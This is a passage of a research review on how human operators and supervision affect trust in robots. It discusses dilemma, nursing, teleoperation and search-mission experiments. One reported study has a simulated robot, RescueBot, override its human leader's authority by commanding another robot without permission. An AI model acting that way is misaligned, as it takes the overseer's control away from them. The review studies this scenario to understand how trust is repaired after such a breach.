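Advisers who recommended action scored higher on both halves of the questionnaire than those who recommended inaction, averaging 4.41 against 3.80 for moral trust and 4.91 against 4.03 for capacity trust. The differences are about 0.4 standard deviations for moral trust and about 0.7 for capacity trust. The advice therefore affected ratings of ability more than ratings of character, which we would not expect if a moral judgement had created a halo effect. The pattern fits the idea that people used the advice as evidence about the adviser. In this story the recommendation that saves more lives is also the more effective one, so participants may have thought that an assistant who missed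 it was bad at the job.

Participants trusted the human adviser more than the robot on moral qualities (4.55 against 3.66), whichever advice the adviser gave. Trust in the adviser's capacity did not differ overall between the two, but it depended much more on the advice when the adviser was a robot.

| Adviser and advice | Capacity trust (0 to 7) | Blame (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, switch the train | 5.15 | 4.16 |
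| Robot, leave it alone | 3.86 | 5.26 |
| Human, switch the train | 4.66 | 3.30 |
| Human, leave it alone | 4.19 | 3.39 |

The robot's capacity score was 1.29 points higher when it recommended action than when it recommended inaction, while the human's was only 0.47 points higher. The robot scored above the human when both recommended action and below the human when both recommended inaction. The evidence that the recommendation affected the robot's score more than the human's is modest. Starr and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a model with an effect than a model without it, and treated values between one third and 3 as inconclusive. The Bayes factor for this interaction was 3.8, just above that range. The robot's advantage for action was also fairly well supported (4.3), but the evidence for its disadvantage for inaction was inconclusive (0.4).

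Participants blamed robots more than humans overall. They trusted an adviser much more when it recommended action, but the evidence that the advice affected blame was inconclusive, so researchers can't use low blame as a sign of high trust.

The exclusions in this experiment could have produced some of the difference between human and robot advisers. Starr and colleagues recruited 555 people and assigned twice as many to the robot adviser as to the human, because they expected to lose more of them. Of the 370 who read about a robot, they removed the 38.9% who said in their comments that a robot was not a meaningful target of blame. Further exclusions left 71 to 77 people in each of the four groups. The remaining robot group therefore contains only people willing to blame a robot, while the human group had no equivalent requirement. This is a smaller problem for the comparison between action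 and inaction, because the same exclusion applied to both versions of the robot's advice.

In every version, the robot makes a recommendation and the repairman makes the final decision, much as a robot's operator might. People evidently still judge a robot by what it recommends when a human decides. But since no version leaves the decision to the robot, the experiment can't show whether the repairman's presence raised the robot's ratings.

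Whether people blame an agent more for acting or for doing nothing also depends on the agent. In earlier research with the same dilemma, people blamed a human more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed a robot more for leaving it alone. Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the story and found this reversal only for a mechanical-looking robot. People blamed a humanoid robot more for acting, as they did a human. The reversal can also disappear when the wording emphasises the victim. Still, most security robots look like machines, so a patrol robot that films a beating from ten metres away might lose more trust than one that drives in to intervene, even among people who have doubts about robots in fights.

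In the coal mine story, the number of deaths changes with the advice, so a bad moral choice cannot be fully separated from a bad decision. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) proposes a better comparison, which tests whether a robot's moral violation affects trust more than a performance failure of equal size. Preliminary results from a simple two-dimensional game indicated that the moral violation had a significant effect on trust, but that isn't enough to conclude that its effect was larger than that of the performance failure.

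### The robot nurse

A series of studies on forced medication is closer to the car park case, because the robot uses physical force against someone. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, combined interviews with 30 residents of Finnish care homes and four experiments with a total of 2,150 participants. In the story, set in 2035, a patient refuses to take medicine. The supervising doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, but the nurse has information suggesting it is not absolutely necessary. The nurse, either a human or a robot, then medicates the patient by force or respects the refusal.

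The experiments measured moral approval with ten items, such as whether the nurse's actions were "morally right" or "inhumane", on a scale from 1 to 7. The results show what affects approval (M in the moderation formula), but not how approval affects perceived reliability.

In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a public library approved less of forcing medication on a patient than of respecting the patient's wishes. They rated the robot nurse about one point lower than the human nurse for using force, but the ratings did not differ significantly when the nurse respected the refusal. The later experiments repeated this pattern. The robot that left the patient alone had also made a decision, and had disobeyed a doctor to do so, so people did not object to the robot making a decision as such.

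People may dislike the general idea of a disobedient robot and still want a particular robot to refuse a particular order. Participants in Złotowski's video experiment felt more threatened by robots that could disobey, but in the nurse story the obedient robot got the lowest approval.

An assumption that robots make worse nurses explains little of why people disapproved more of the robot's use of force than of the human's. Laakasuo and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence saying either that the nurse performed tasks competently and that its colleagues praised its abilities, or that it made constant mistakes and its colleagues doubted it. They recruited 1,200 people online and analysed the answers of 981. The robot that used force still scored lower than the human who did so, by 0.58 points when both were competent and 0.68 when both were incompetent.

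But the sentence about competence had a large effect of its own, and people approved more of competent nurses' decisions. A study that measures approval after the story will therefore overestimate the coefficient b2, because part of the correlation comes from competence raising approval.

Laakasuo and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that impressions of competence and likability matter when people judge human decisions but not when they judge robot decisions. Their test of whether competence mattered differently for humans and robots was not significant (p = .24). They did find a narrower difference. People preferred an incompetent human nurse to follow the order and a competent one to refuse it, but their preference for the robot did not reverse with its competence.

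People wanted the incompetent human to do as the doctor said, but did not want the same of the incompetent robot. This suggests that they did not see supervision as a remedy for a robot's incompetence. Perhaps they found force by an incompetent robot too alarming for any order to justify.

Another experiment, with 268 library visitors, varied what happened to the patient the next day. The patient either stayed in the same health or died of a sudden illness that nothing in the story linked to the nurse. People approved less of the nurse's decision if the patient died, whichever decision it was. When the nurse had used force, approval fell by 0.60 points for the robot and 0.46 for the human, although the fall for the human was not quite statistically significant.

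The car park story ends with the victim getting away, which probably makes the intervention seem more right and certainly makes the robot seem more effective. Approval and perceived competence would rise together because both depend on the ending. An experimenter could stop the story just as the robot drives between the two people, ask whether it was right to intervene, and only then reveal what happened.

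### Approving of a robot and expecting it to work

Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied delivery robots that witness violence and found that people didn't always think the interventions they liked best were the most effective, so approval doesn't spread to every other judgement. In one online questionnaire, 80 people judged whether a robot should intervene at all. In another, 100 people judged different ways of calming the conflict. The researchers varied whether the violence was verbal or physical, whether it came from a civilian or the police, and whether the robot was humanoid or on wheels. Participants agreed more with human intervention than with robot intervention, yet they often thought that robots would be more effective.

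People can therefore believe that a robot would be better at breaking up fights and still not want it to do so. They might worry about what happens when it makes a mistake, or feel that stopping violence is a duty people owe each other. A company that asked people only how effective the robot would be could wrongly conclude that the public was ready for it.

The split does not show that approval and perceived competence are unrelated. Averages can differ in opposite directions while the two ratings rise together from person to person, as in this invented example:

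| Person | Human: approval | Human: effectiveness | Robot: approval | Robot: effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

(All values are invented.)

Chloe approves of everything more than Ana does and expects everything to work better. Within each pair of columns, one more point of approval goes with one more point of effectiveness. On average, though, the three people approve more of the human and think the robot more effective. A researcher who merged approval and effectiveness into a single score would get 5 for the human and 4.5 for the robot, and would miss that the robot scored two points lower on approval and one point higher on effectiveness.

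Researchers therefore need to ask about approval and competence separately, even if the two correlate strongly. This also applies to experiments on operators. If an operator makes people think of the robot's intervention as partly human, they might approve of it more but think it no more effective, or even less so.

Both samples are small for studies that vary so many factors. "Effective" here means effective at calming a conflict, which is only part of what the MDMT means by "capable" or "reliable". Participants preferred some strategies to others, and filming was among the ones they liked. A robot that films does not physically come between people, so a general preference for human intervention may partly reflect what people imagine the robot doing.

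The preference for humans may also depend on the country. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* found a small preference for human defenders in Japan but not in the United States, where people were also more accepting of lethal force by a robot. Results from one country may therefore not apply to others.

### Whether an operator helps because someone can answer for the act

An operator might improve ratings even if nobody thinks the robot works better, because people may be more comfortable with a risky act when they know who will be held responsible for it.

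In the Finnish interviews, the 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, heard the version of the story in which a robot medicates the patient by force. About two thirds held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. Many weren't sure who should ultimately be responsible but were adamant that it was not the robot. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, about half held the nurse responsible. A 91-year-old woman said that she "would not fully trust that robot" and wanted a person behind it before she would follow its instructions.

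The residents wanted someone to talk to as well as someone to blame. They said that a human nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient, whereas nobody could negotiate with the robot. A human supervisor can accept responsibility afterwards or give reasons at the time, but an operator who watches through cameras and never speaks can only accept responsibility. If people are reassured by hearing reasons, adding a loudspeaker to the robot might improve its ratings more than adding an operator.

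There is better evidence that a human's role changes who gets the blame. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments with 780 people. Participants read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. The system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

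The first experiment, with 260 people, compared three levels of human control. A human "in the loop" has to authorise each decision, a human "on the loop" steps in only when necessary, and a human "out of the loop" has no control once the system is in use. The third arrangement is close to a robot acting alone.

Ratings of the nurse's responsibility were almost the same whether the nurse was in the loop or on the loop, but both differed from the ratings without human control by more than 1.39 standard deviations. Ratings of the IT staff's and the board's responsibility also differed between the cases with and without human control, by more than 0.73 standard deviations. Ratings of the AI system's responsibility were effectively the same in all three cases.

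This last result counts against a simple version of the credit account, in which people divide a fixed amount of blame between human and machine. If that were right, the AI system should have received more blame when there was no nurse to share it. The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Furlough and colleagues, in which people blamed a robot more when they read that it was autonomous. This may be because people take "autonomous" to describe the robot's own abilities, while the hospital stories changed only what the human could do and kept the AI's error the same.

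The second experiment, with 520 people, used the same three arrangements and also varied whether the system met two requirements for meaningful human control. The system had to respond reliably to the reasons that the relevant humans would consider decisive, and its behaviour had to be traceable to at least one person who understood what it could and couldn't do. When the system failed to meet these requirements, people blamed the IT staff and the board significantly more, but did not blame the nurse or the AI system significantly more or less. So people still hold the person closest to the error responsible when the design was poor, and they blame those higher up as well.

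These results support half of the accountability explanation, that people treat a human who can step in as answerable. The experiments did not test the other half, that having someone answerable raises trust in the machine, because they measured responsibility after a death and not how dependable or skilled people thought the system was. The system was also hospital software, and people may react differently to a robot that uses physical force.

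Even if the explanation is right, it is unclear why accountability should make a robot seem more reliable, since holding someone responsible does not in itself make the robot work better. People might infer that an operator who will be blamed for errors watches more carefully, or that a company that puts a named person in charge has tested its robot properly. Without some such inference, accountability should mainly affect approval, or trust in the robot and operator together, and not the robot's own Reliable and Competent scores.

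Who the operator answers to also matters. Seassau and colleagues treat police violence as a special case, and it would be a special case for accountability too. If police officers are beating someone in the car park and the operator works for the police, the victim has little reason to be reassured by the operator.

### Whether people object to the act whoever supervises it

The opposing interpretation is that people judge the act itself, and supervision does little to change their minds. Some of the care home residents focused so much on the patient's loss of control that they forgot the story involved a robot. For them, a human supervisor could hardly have solved this problem, because the doctor who supervised the nurse had ordered the forced medication.

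Laakasuo and colleagues tested supervision in an experiment with 500 people, in which the supervising doctor was either a human or an advanced AI. Approval was not especially low when an AI gave the order and a robot carried it out, although it should have been if people wanted a human who could answer for the act. The robot nurse that used force scored 1.44 points lower on approval than the human nurse who did, and there was no sign that this gap depended on whether the doctor was a human or an AI (p = .80). The kind of doctor also made no significant difference overall.

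The source of the order mattered in one respect. People approved more of a nurse's refusal to use force when the order came from an AI than when it came from a human. Approval was highest when a robot nurse disobeyed an AI doctor, which is hard to explain if people mainly want a human in the chain of command.

The experiment is better at ruling out a large effect of supervision than a small one. It had eight groups of about 62 people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in the earlier calculation about moderation, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 points between ratings of a robot that used force under a human doctor and one that did so under an AI doctor, but it could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 points.

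The doctor also isn't much like the operator in the car park. The doctor gives the order that people object to, and isn't described as watching the robot or stopping it. A supervisor who could prevent a wrong might reassure many more people than one who orders it. Every version of the story also includes some kind of supervisor, so the experiment doesn't compare supervision with none.

In all four experiments, people objected more to force by a robot than to the same force by a human. The evidence better supports the claim that who carries out the act matters, at least for acts that people find wrong, while who supervises it matters little. An operator would therefore help most by making the act seem partly human, which teleoperation might do but monitoring might not.

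For moral approval, the evidence so far somewhat favours the opposing reading over the accountability explanation. Laakasuo and colleagues varied the supervisor and found little effect, whereas support for the accountability explanation comes mostly from interviews and studies of blame. Neither reading has been properly tested for perceived reliability or competence.

An experiment could use three versions of the car park story. In one, the robot is alone. In another, an operator is watching and can stop it. In the third, nobody can stop it, but a named officer is publicly responsible for everything it does. If people value an operator as a backup, only the operator who can stop the robot should raise its ratings. If they want someone to answer for the act, the officer should raise the ratings too. If they object to the act itself, neither should raise them much when most people find the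 robot's act wrong.

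## Experiments with real robots and real operators

Adding an operator to a real robot, unlike adding one to a written story, usually changes what the robot does. A person who takes over from software may time the robot's movements better, make fewer mistakes and adapt to whoever is in front of it, so people may trust the robot more simply because it works better. Experiments that change who controls the robot therefore measure the effects of control and performance together. The Wizard of Oz method can isolate the effect of participants' beliefs if a hidden person controls the robot every time and the experimenters change only what they tell participants.

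The backup, needs-help and credit accounts all concern what people infer from knowing that a robot has an operator. An operator could also raise a robot's ratings by making it better at its job, even if all three accounts were false.

### Changing who controls the robot

In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, people rated a robot higher when an operator controlled it, but the robot also performed better under that control. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, carried materials in a basket between a participant at a work desk and an experimenter at a storage desk. Over about an hour, the participant built and painted a wooden birdhouse.

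In the earlier sessions, a hidden operator controlled the robot for 20 people. The researchers then used data from those sessions to train software to imitate the operator, and tested it on 20 new people. Each participant met only one version of the robot, and the researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random.

| Average rating | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.10 | 3.54 |
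| Fluency of the collaboration | 3.89 | 3.53 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.70 | 3.33 |
| Perceived safety | 3.87 | 3.89 |

The differences in trust, fluency and intelligence were significant, although the researchers had expected the software to do about as well as the operator. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the published p-values suggest (.002 for trust and .003 for intelligence). Each participant rated the robot three times, and the test statistics are too large to have come from 20 ratings per group, so the analysis apparently treated each person's three ratings as coming from different people. In a rough recalculation with 20 people per group and the published standard deviations, the difference in trust is still significant (p is about .02), but the difference in intelligence falls just short (p is about .07).

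The larger problem is that the software was worse at handovers than the operator. An observer judged about 37% of its handovers to be bad, and far fewer of the operator's. The software used only the position of the participant's upper body, while the operator could also see what was on the desk and which step the participant had just finished. The software sometimes mistook a painting gesture for a signal and sent the robot over too early, or made it reach into the middle of the desk and hit the birdhouse. Once the software had classified a handover as finished, it stopped monitoring the participant, so the robot couldn't wait for someone who still wanted to give something back.

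People would presumably trust an assistant less if it kept interrupting them, whoever controlled it. The gap in trust is therefore poor evidence that an operator reassures people, especially since the researchers did not tell participants who was in control. Perceived safety hardly differed, perhaps because a badly timed delivery of glue is annoying but not dangerous.

After the sessions with the software, the researchers asked participants to guess who had controlled the robot. Thirteen said it was autonomous, three said a person had controlled it, and four were unsure. Those who guessed it was autonomous pointed to errors they thought a human would have avoided, while those who guessed there was an operator mentioned how well it had collaborated and responded to their gaze. Because they were inferring this from the robot's performance, people who are asked after an encounter and say a robot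 had an operator would probably also rate it as more reliable, even if their belief about the operator had no effect on the rating.

Over the three stages of a session (preparation, assembly and painting), ratings rose significantly when the operator was in control, but only slightly and not significantly when the software was. The researchers suggest that participants became more familiar with the robot and the task, and that the operator adapted to each person. The operator's choices support the second explanation. At first the operator mostly held the basket out in the same central position, but later the position varied from person to person. A model trained on the rest of the data predicted the operator's chosen position with 92% accuracy in the first fifth of the handovers, but with only 71% to 77% accuracy in the last three fifths.

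Both groups spent about the same time with the robot, so familiarity can't explain why the operator's group gave higher ratings overall. Adaptation could explain part of that gap, but adapting is a way of performing better.

In *Human perception in social tasks* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta, 2026), participants interacted with a robot controlled by either an operator or a large language model, which is software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own. The robot performed two tasks, both while standing still and while moving. Operators did better when the task required spatial awareness and an understanding of context, but people viewed the autonomous robot more favourably when the task required quick access to a wide range of information.

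The language model had no visual input, so it unsurprisingly did worse on spatial tasks. A person can't match a language model's range of facts. Either result might have changed if the researchers had given the model a camera or the operator a search engine. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which controller suited each task than of what people think of operators.

In both experiments, people tended to give higher ratings to whichever arrangement worked better, as with the steering robot in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*. In the car park, an operator who is better than the software at telling the attacker from the victim should raise the robot's ratings among people who see it work, but a slow or distracted operator could lower them.

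### Changing only what people believe

In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of people's beliefs about whether a human is controlling a robot. Their humanoid robot copied the movements of a person who wore an exo-suit, a wearable frame that senses its wearer's movements, and saw through the robot's cameras with a virtual reality headset. The experimenters told about half of their 33 participants that the robot was autonomous and the rest that a human was controlling it.

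Each participant arranged boxes and towers in a miniature room, then explained to a learner how to copy the arrangement in a full-size one. They taught both the robot and a human, and half met the robot first. Bennett and colleagues expected people to rate the robot as more successful when it was described as "teleoperated", because earlier research had linked autonomy with more blame and scrutiny. They found no evidence of this, but the average rating of the robot's success was already 6.12 out of 7, which left little room for either description to raise it. They did not ask about trust or reliability.

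People rated the robot as less capable than the human learner (5.97 against 6.88) and as worse at understanding instructions. Participants who believed a person was controlling the robot rated its understanding no higher than those who believed it was autonomous, even though a human operator could understand them as well as anyone in the room. Bennett and colleagues suggest that people see a robot's body as a limit on the abilities of whoever controls it. If so, an operator's skill will not automatically make the robot seem more skilled.

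The description did change how much people said to the robot. They used an average of 205 words to instruct it when they thought a human was in control, but only 73 when they thought it was autonomous. The standard deviation in the "teleoperated" group was 182 words, so a few very talkative people may account for much of the difference. People in this group also thought afterwards that they had given the robot a more complex arrangement. Bennett and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people gave the "teleoperated" robot more credit for succeeding. But people could easily have thought the arrangement was complex just because they had used so many words to describe it.

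Bennett and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments whose results seem to conflict. In one, by Choi and colleagues, people who exchanged a brief greeting with a robot found it more intelligent if they believed it was autonomous. The crafting robot, by contrast, seemed more intelligent with an operator. The two results are compatible if people find the same performance more impressive from a robot working alone, but an operator usually improves the performance.

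In the other study, by Weiss and colleagues, people watched videos of a robot working with a person. Those who saw a teleoperated robot thought they would have felt the same about working with an autonomous one, but those who saw an autonomous robot said they would have preferred a teleoperated one. Perhaps people want an operator mainly when they notice that the robot doesn't have one.

Fallahi and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they used the MDMT. Their 33 participants met Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, in a University of Hertfordshire research house, and were asked to imagine that they were looking after a friend's home and cat. An experimenter always controlled the robot remotely, but told 16 participants that it was acting independently and 17 that a human operator was controlling it.

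| MDMT subscale | Told autonomous | Told remotely controlled | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 5.62 | 5.13 | .35 |
| Capable | 5.85 | 5.10 | .14 |
| Ethical | 6.01 | 5.88 | .94 |
| Sincere | 6.36 | 5.16 | .04 |

Average ratings on all four subscales were higher for the supposedly autonomous robot, but only the difference in sincerity was significant (p = .04). This is weak evidence when four subscales are tested, but the result makes sense, because "genuine" and "authentic" are odd words for a robot when someone in another room supplies everything it says.

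The small sample makes the other results hard to interpret. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, the data are compatible with the "autonomous" robot seeming anywhere from 1.4 points more reliable to 0.4 points less reliable than the "remotely controlled" one. Fallahi and colleagues' data therefore don't show that believing a robot has an operator lowers its perceived reliability, but they are evidence against a large increase.

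The two groups differed in more than whether they believed an operator controlled the robot. To make the operator convincing, the experimenters showed the "remotely controlled" group the control room. A controller also came in before each task to adjust the robot and announced, "It's ready for the next scenario." A robot that needs adjusting every few minutes looks less capable, so the lower ratings may come from these visits rather than from the idea of an operator. The ratings fit the needs-help account, but only because the experiment made the robot look as if it needed help. By chance, the people in this group also scored higher on conscientiousness, a personality trait that may affect how people respond to instructions.

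An experiment could separate the effect of believing that a robot has an operator from the effect of the robot's performance by varying both. Either a person or software would control the robot, and the experimenters would tell half of the participants in each group that it had an operator and the other half that it didn't. Comparing participants' judgements between the two descriptions would show the effect of belief, and comparing them between the two controllers would show the effect of performance. The experiment would also show whether people forgive a clumsy robot more readily when they think a person is controlling it. None of the experiments described here varied both belief and performance.

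### Whether greater autonomy raises trust in general

Fallahi and colleagues expected people to trust the "autonomous" robot more, contrary to the idea that oversight increases trust. They cite a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, as finding that greater autonomy tends to increase trust. The published results of that analysis don't support such a specific claim.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined 69 correlations from 10 papers and 47 experimental effects from 11. It grouped the possible influences on trust into those related to the robot, the human and the environment, and split the robot-related ones into performance and other attributes, such as personality and appearance. It measured experimental effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard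 deviation. The average effect across all factors was 0.71. The average for robot performance was also 0.71, but it came from only two experiments, with 554 people in total. Across five correlational studies, performance correlated with trust at .34.

The results tables contain no separate effect for autonomy. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), a longer account of the same research, lists "level of automation" as a performance factor, along with reliability, predictability, failure rates and false alarms. The average for this category shows that people trust a robot more when it performs better, but not whether they trust it more when it has more autonomy. Factors such as reliability and failure rates could make the average effect large and positive even if autonomy had no effect or reduced trust.

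Fallahi and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis as evidence that trust falls when robots carry out essential tasks without human supervision. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a newer meta-analysis, also updates and expands on the 2011 one. The 2011 meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence against the idea that an operator helps.

Trust in the crafting robot differed by 0.56 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, between the operator's sessions and the software's. This is close to the effect of 0.71 that Hancock and colleagues found for performance. The comparison is rough because their figure comes from two experiments that changed performance in other ways, but it suggests that better handovers alone could have produced the whole difference.

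### What people do when an operator is nearby

Most of these results come from questionnaires, but *How Does Presence of a Human Operator Companion Influence People's Interaction* (Sun and Carruth, 2018) is based on video of people's behaviour. Sun and Carruth put a robot with a bowl of candy in the busy student union and main library at Mississippi State University. On one day at each place, an operator stood near the robot. On another day, at the same time of day, the operator controlled it from out of sight, so that it seemed to act by itself. One camera recorded everyone who passed through the area, and another recorded how many candies each person took.

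Sun and Carruth found that when the robot was alone, more people approached it and people were more likely to take extra candy from it than when its operator was there. They had thought that a human companion might draw people to the robot, much as a dog makes strangers more likely to talk to its owner. They suggest that people felt watched when the operator was there, and that this kept some of them from approaching.

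People may have approached the lone robot more often for reasons other than trust. A robot wandering around by itself is a more unusual sight, and people may have avoided the accompanied robot because they didn't want to talk to the person beside it. Walking up to a bowl of candy also involves very little of the vulnerability that is part of trust.

Taking extra candy is even less informative about trust, because the person who takes it is not relying on the robot for anything. It shows that people didn't expect the robot to stop or report them, but they may have had no opinion about whether it was reliable. Someone who thought the robot was very good at monitoring its surroundings would have had a reason to take less.

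The comparison also covers only four days, two with a visible operator and two without. If one person takes a handful, others in the queue may do the same, so people filmed on the same day aren't independent observations. A robot becomes less of a novelty after its first visit. To be confident that the operator caused the difference, the researchers would need many more days, with and without a visible operator, in random order.

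Even so, the study suggests that a visible operator can change people's behaviour without changing what they think of the robot. In the car park, an onlooker might keep away from a robot with an operator beside it because they don't want to be a witness. A better sign of trust would be the victim running behind the robot instead of towards the street, because they would be relying on it for protection.

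Behaviour that involves some reliance can still be ambiguous. Pepper asked participants in Fallahi and colleagues' experiment to show it some identification, fill the cat's bowl, solve a Sudoku puzzle and dance. For the cat's bowl, it recommended a clear liquid from a bottle labelled "diluted cleaning solution" over a red one. People were about equally willing to do what it asked whether or not they believed it had an operator. For instance, 13 of 16 people in the "autonomous" group showed their identification, as did 12 of 17 in the other group.

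Fallahi and colleagues note that participants may have complied because they thought the experiment required it. Participants also knew that experimenters were in the building, who would presumably not let them poison a cat. People in a laboratory may assume that somebody is supervising the robot even when they have just heard that it acts alone. If so, such experiments will underestimate the effect of an operator.

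### Giving authority back after a robot oversteps

In each of these experiments, the operator's role stayed the same. In *Put Words into Action*, Kroon (2025) studied what happens when a robot exceeds its authority and then offers to give some of it back. The 30 participants each led a simulated search-and-rescue team on a computer, so they judged the robot as the person in charge rather than as an outsider.

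The team had two software robots. HelperBot followed orders, while RescueBot searched by itself but had to ask the participant before it used HelperBot. About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to help it without asking. It then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also gave up some of its authority and began recommending actions and waiting for a decision instead of announcing what it would do. These participants also got a button to forbid RescueBot from working with HelperBot.

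| Average trust score | Before the overstep | Just after it | End of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and returned authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Average trust kept falling in both groups, by 5.9 points after RescueBot returned authority and by 1.4 points after the promise alone, but this difference was not significant (p = .15). With 15 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points, so it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

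Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it to forbid the robots from working together. Eight of the nine later allowed it again, although some then changed their minds, and five ended the mission with cooperation allowed. People evidently found the control useful, even though having it did not raise their trust scores. Someone can want to be able to stop a robot without trusting it, and may want this because they don't trust it.

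Returning authority may also have made RescueBot less useful. A robot that waits for decisions stands still if its leader misses a message, and Kroon found from the logs that some participants had missed messages or answered them wrongly. They then complained that the robots had gone silent. The simulation also slowed from about a tenth of a second per step at the start to more than a second towards the end, and several participants said the robots were too slow. The slowdown affected both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may explain part of the overall decline. A robot that offers people more control can therefore lose some of their trust because it works less well. The crafting experiment had the same confound between control and performance.

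People's judgements of a robot may also depend on whether it did wrong by error or by choice. RescueBot ignored the participant's authority in order to get on with the rescue, not by mistake. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had people follow a virtual human or a robot through a simulated military mission. When the partner led them into danger, it explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered when it explained that it had made an error, but only ratings of its ability recovered when it explained that it had made a choice. The results did not differ between the virtual human and the robot.

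If this also applies to RescueBot, a promise to do better was unlikely to repair much, because participants had little reason to doubt its ability. Returning authority seems a more fitting remedy, since it limits what the robot can choose to do. But some participants may not have noticed anything to repair. One, from the group that received only the promise, said that the robots had acted entirely on the participant's own decisions. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a more obvious overstep, such as a robot that leaves a victim behind after its leader has told it to stay.

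## Whether an operator makes a robot more reliable in fact

People who rate a robot as more reliable because it has an operator are right only if the operator improves its results. An operator may catch a failure in time, as people who see the operator as a backup expect, but can also stop or misdirect a robot that was about to succeed. Which effect matters more depends largely on how often the robot fails without help.

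### How good an operator has to be

Suppose a robot does the same kind of task many times, and r is the proportion of tasks it would complete successfully by itself. Three more numbers describe the operator:

- w is the chance that the operator spoils a task the robot would have completed
- d is the chance that the operator notices, in time, that the robot is failing
- f is the chance that the operator fixes a failure after noticing it

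The robot and operator together succeed when the robot would have succeeded and the operator doesn't spoil it, which happens in r(1 − w) of the tasks. They also succeed when the robot would have failed but the operator notices and fixes the problem, which happens in (1 − r)·d·f of them. Adding these gives the joint success rate, R:

R = r(1 − w) + (1 − r)·d·f

For example, a robot with r = 0.90 would complete 900 of 1,000 tasks and fail 100. An operator with d = 0.6 and f = 0.8 notices 60 of the failures and fixes 48. If w = 0.02, the operator also spoils 18 of the 900 successes, leaving 930 completed tasks and R = 0.930. If w = 0.06, the operator spoils 54 and R = 0.894, slightly below the robot's 0.90 without an operator.

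The operator makes no difference overall when the successes spoiled, r·w, equal the failures fixed, (1 − r)·d·f. The break-even value of w is therefore d·f·(1 − r)/r. For this robot, that is 0.48 × 0.10/0.90, or about 0.053. For a robot with r = 0.99, it is about 0.005, so the same operator would make that robot less reliable by spoiling more than about one success in 200.

| Robot alone (r) | R if w = 0.02 | R if w = 0.06 | Break-even w |
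|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.830 | 0.802 | 0.206 |
| 0.90 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.935 | 0.005 |

(All values are illustrative, with d = 0.6 and f = 0.8.)

An operator who spoils 2% of successes raises the 0.90 robot's reliability by three percentage points but lowers the 0.99 robot's by one and a half. Better monitoring can't change this much, because even an operator who noticed and fixed every failure of the 0.99 robot would make it less reliable overall by spoiling more than about 1% of its successes.

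The formula gives every failure equal weight, which is often unreasonable. A spoiled success may cause a minute's delay, while a failure may mean the robot hits someone. If each failure the operator prevents would have been ten times as harmful as each success the operator spoils, the break-even w for the 0.99 robot rises to about 0.05. The formula also treats d as fixed, although people probably notice a smaller share of failures when failures are rare and watching is dull.

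### Search missions with and without an operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* tested on real robots how much an operator helps. Its missions copied those of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which robots search unknown tunnels and caves for objects.

The researchers compared robots with and without an operator in only 12 of the 16 missions. The other four were earlier one-hour cave runs, all with an operator, which they reanalysed. Operators had steered the robots directly only 3.6% of the time, so the researchers wondered how well the robots would do without them.

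The 12 new missions each lasted half an hour and took place on three courses in Brisbane, with 16 objects hidden on each course. Two expert operators, who had each done about 100 missions before, took turns. Each operator worked with the robots on a course and later watched them search it by themselves. The missions usually used three robots, some with tracks and some with four legs.

| Objects found (of 16) | With operator | Robots by themselves |
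|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total (of 96) | 90 | 79 |

The published total for the robots alone is 81, apparently because it includes two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out.

Most of the difference comes from one mission, in which an added obstacle left a narrow gap and the robots failed to explore the area beyond it. The scores were equal in half of the pairs. The researchers concluded that robots can do as well by themselves when the ground is easy and the layout predictable. On the third course, the robots covered about the same area with or without an operator.

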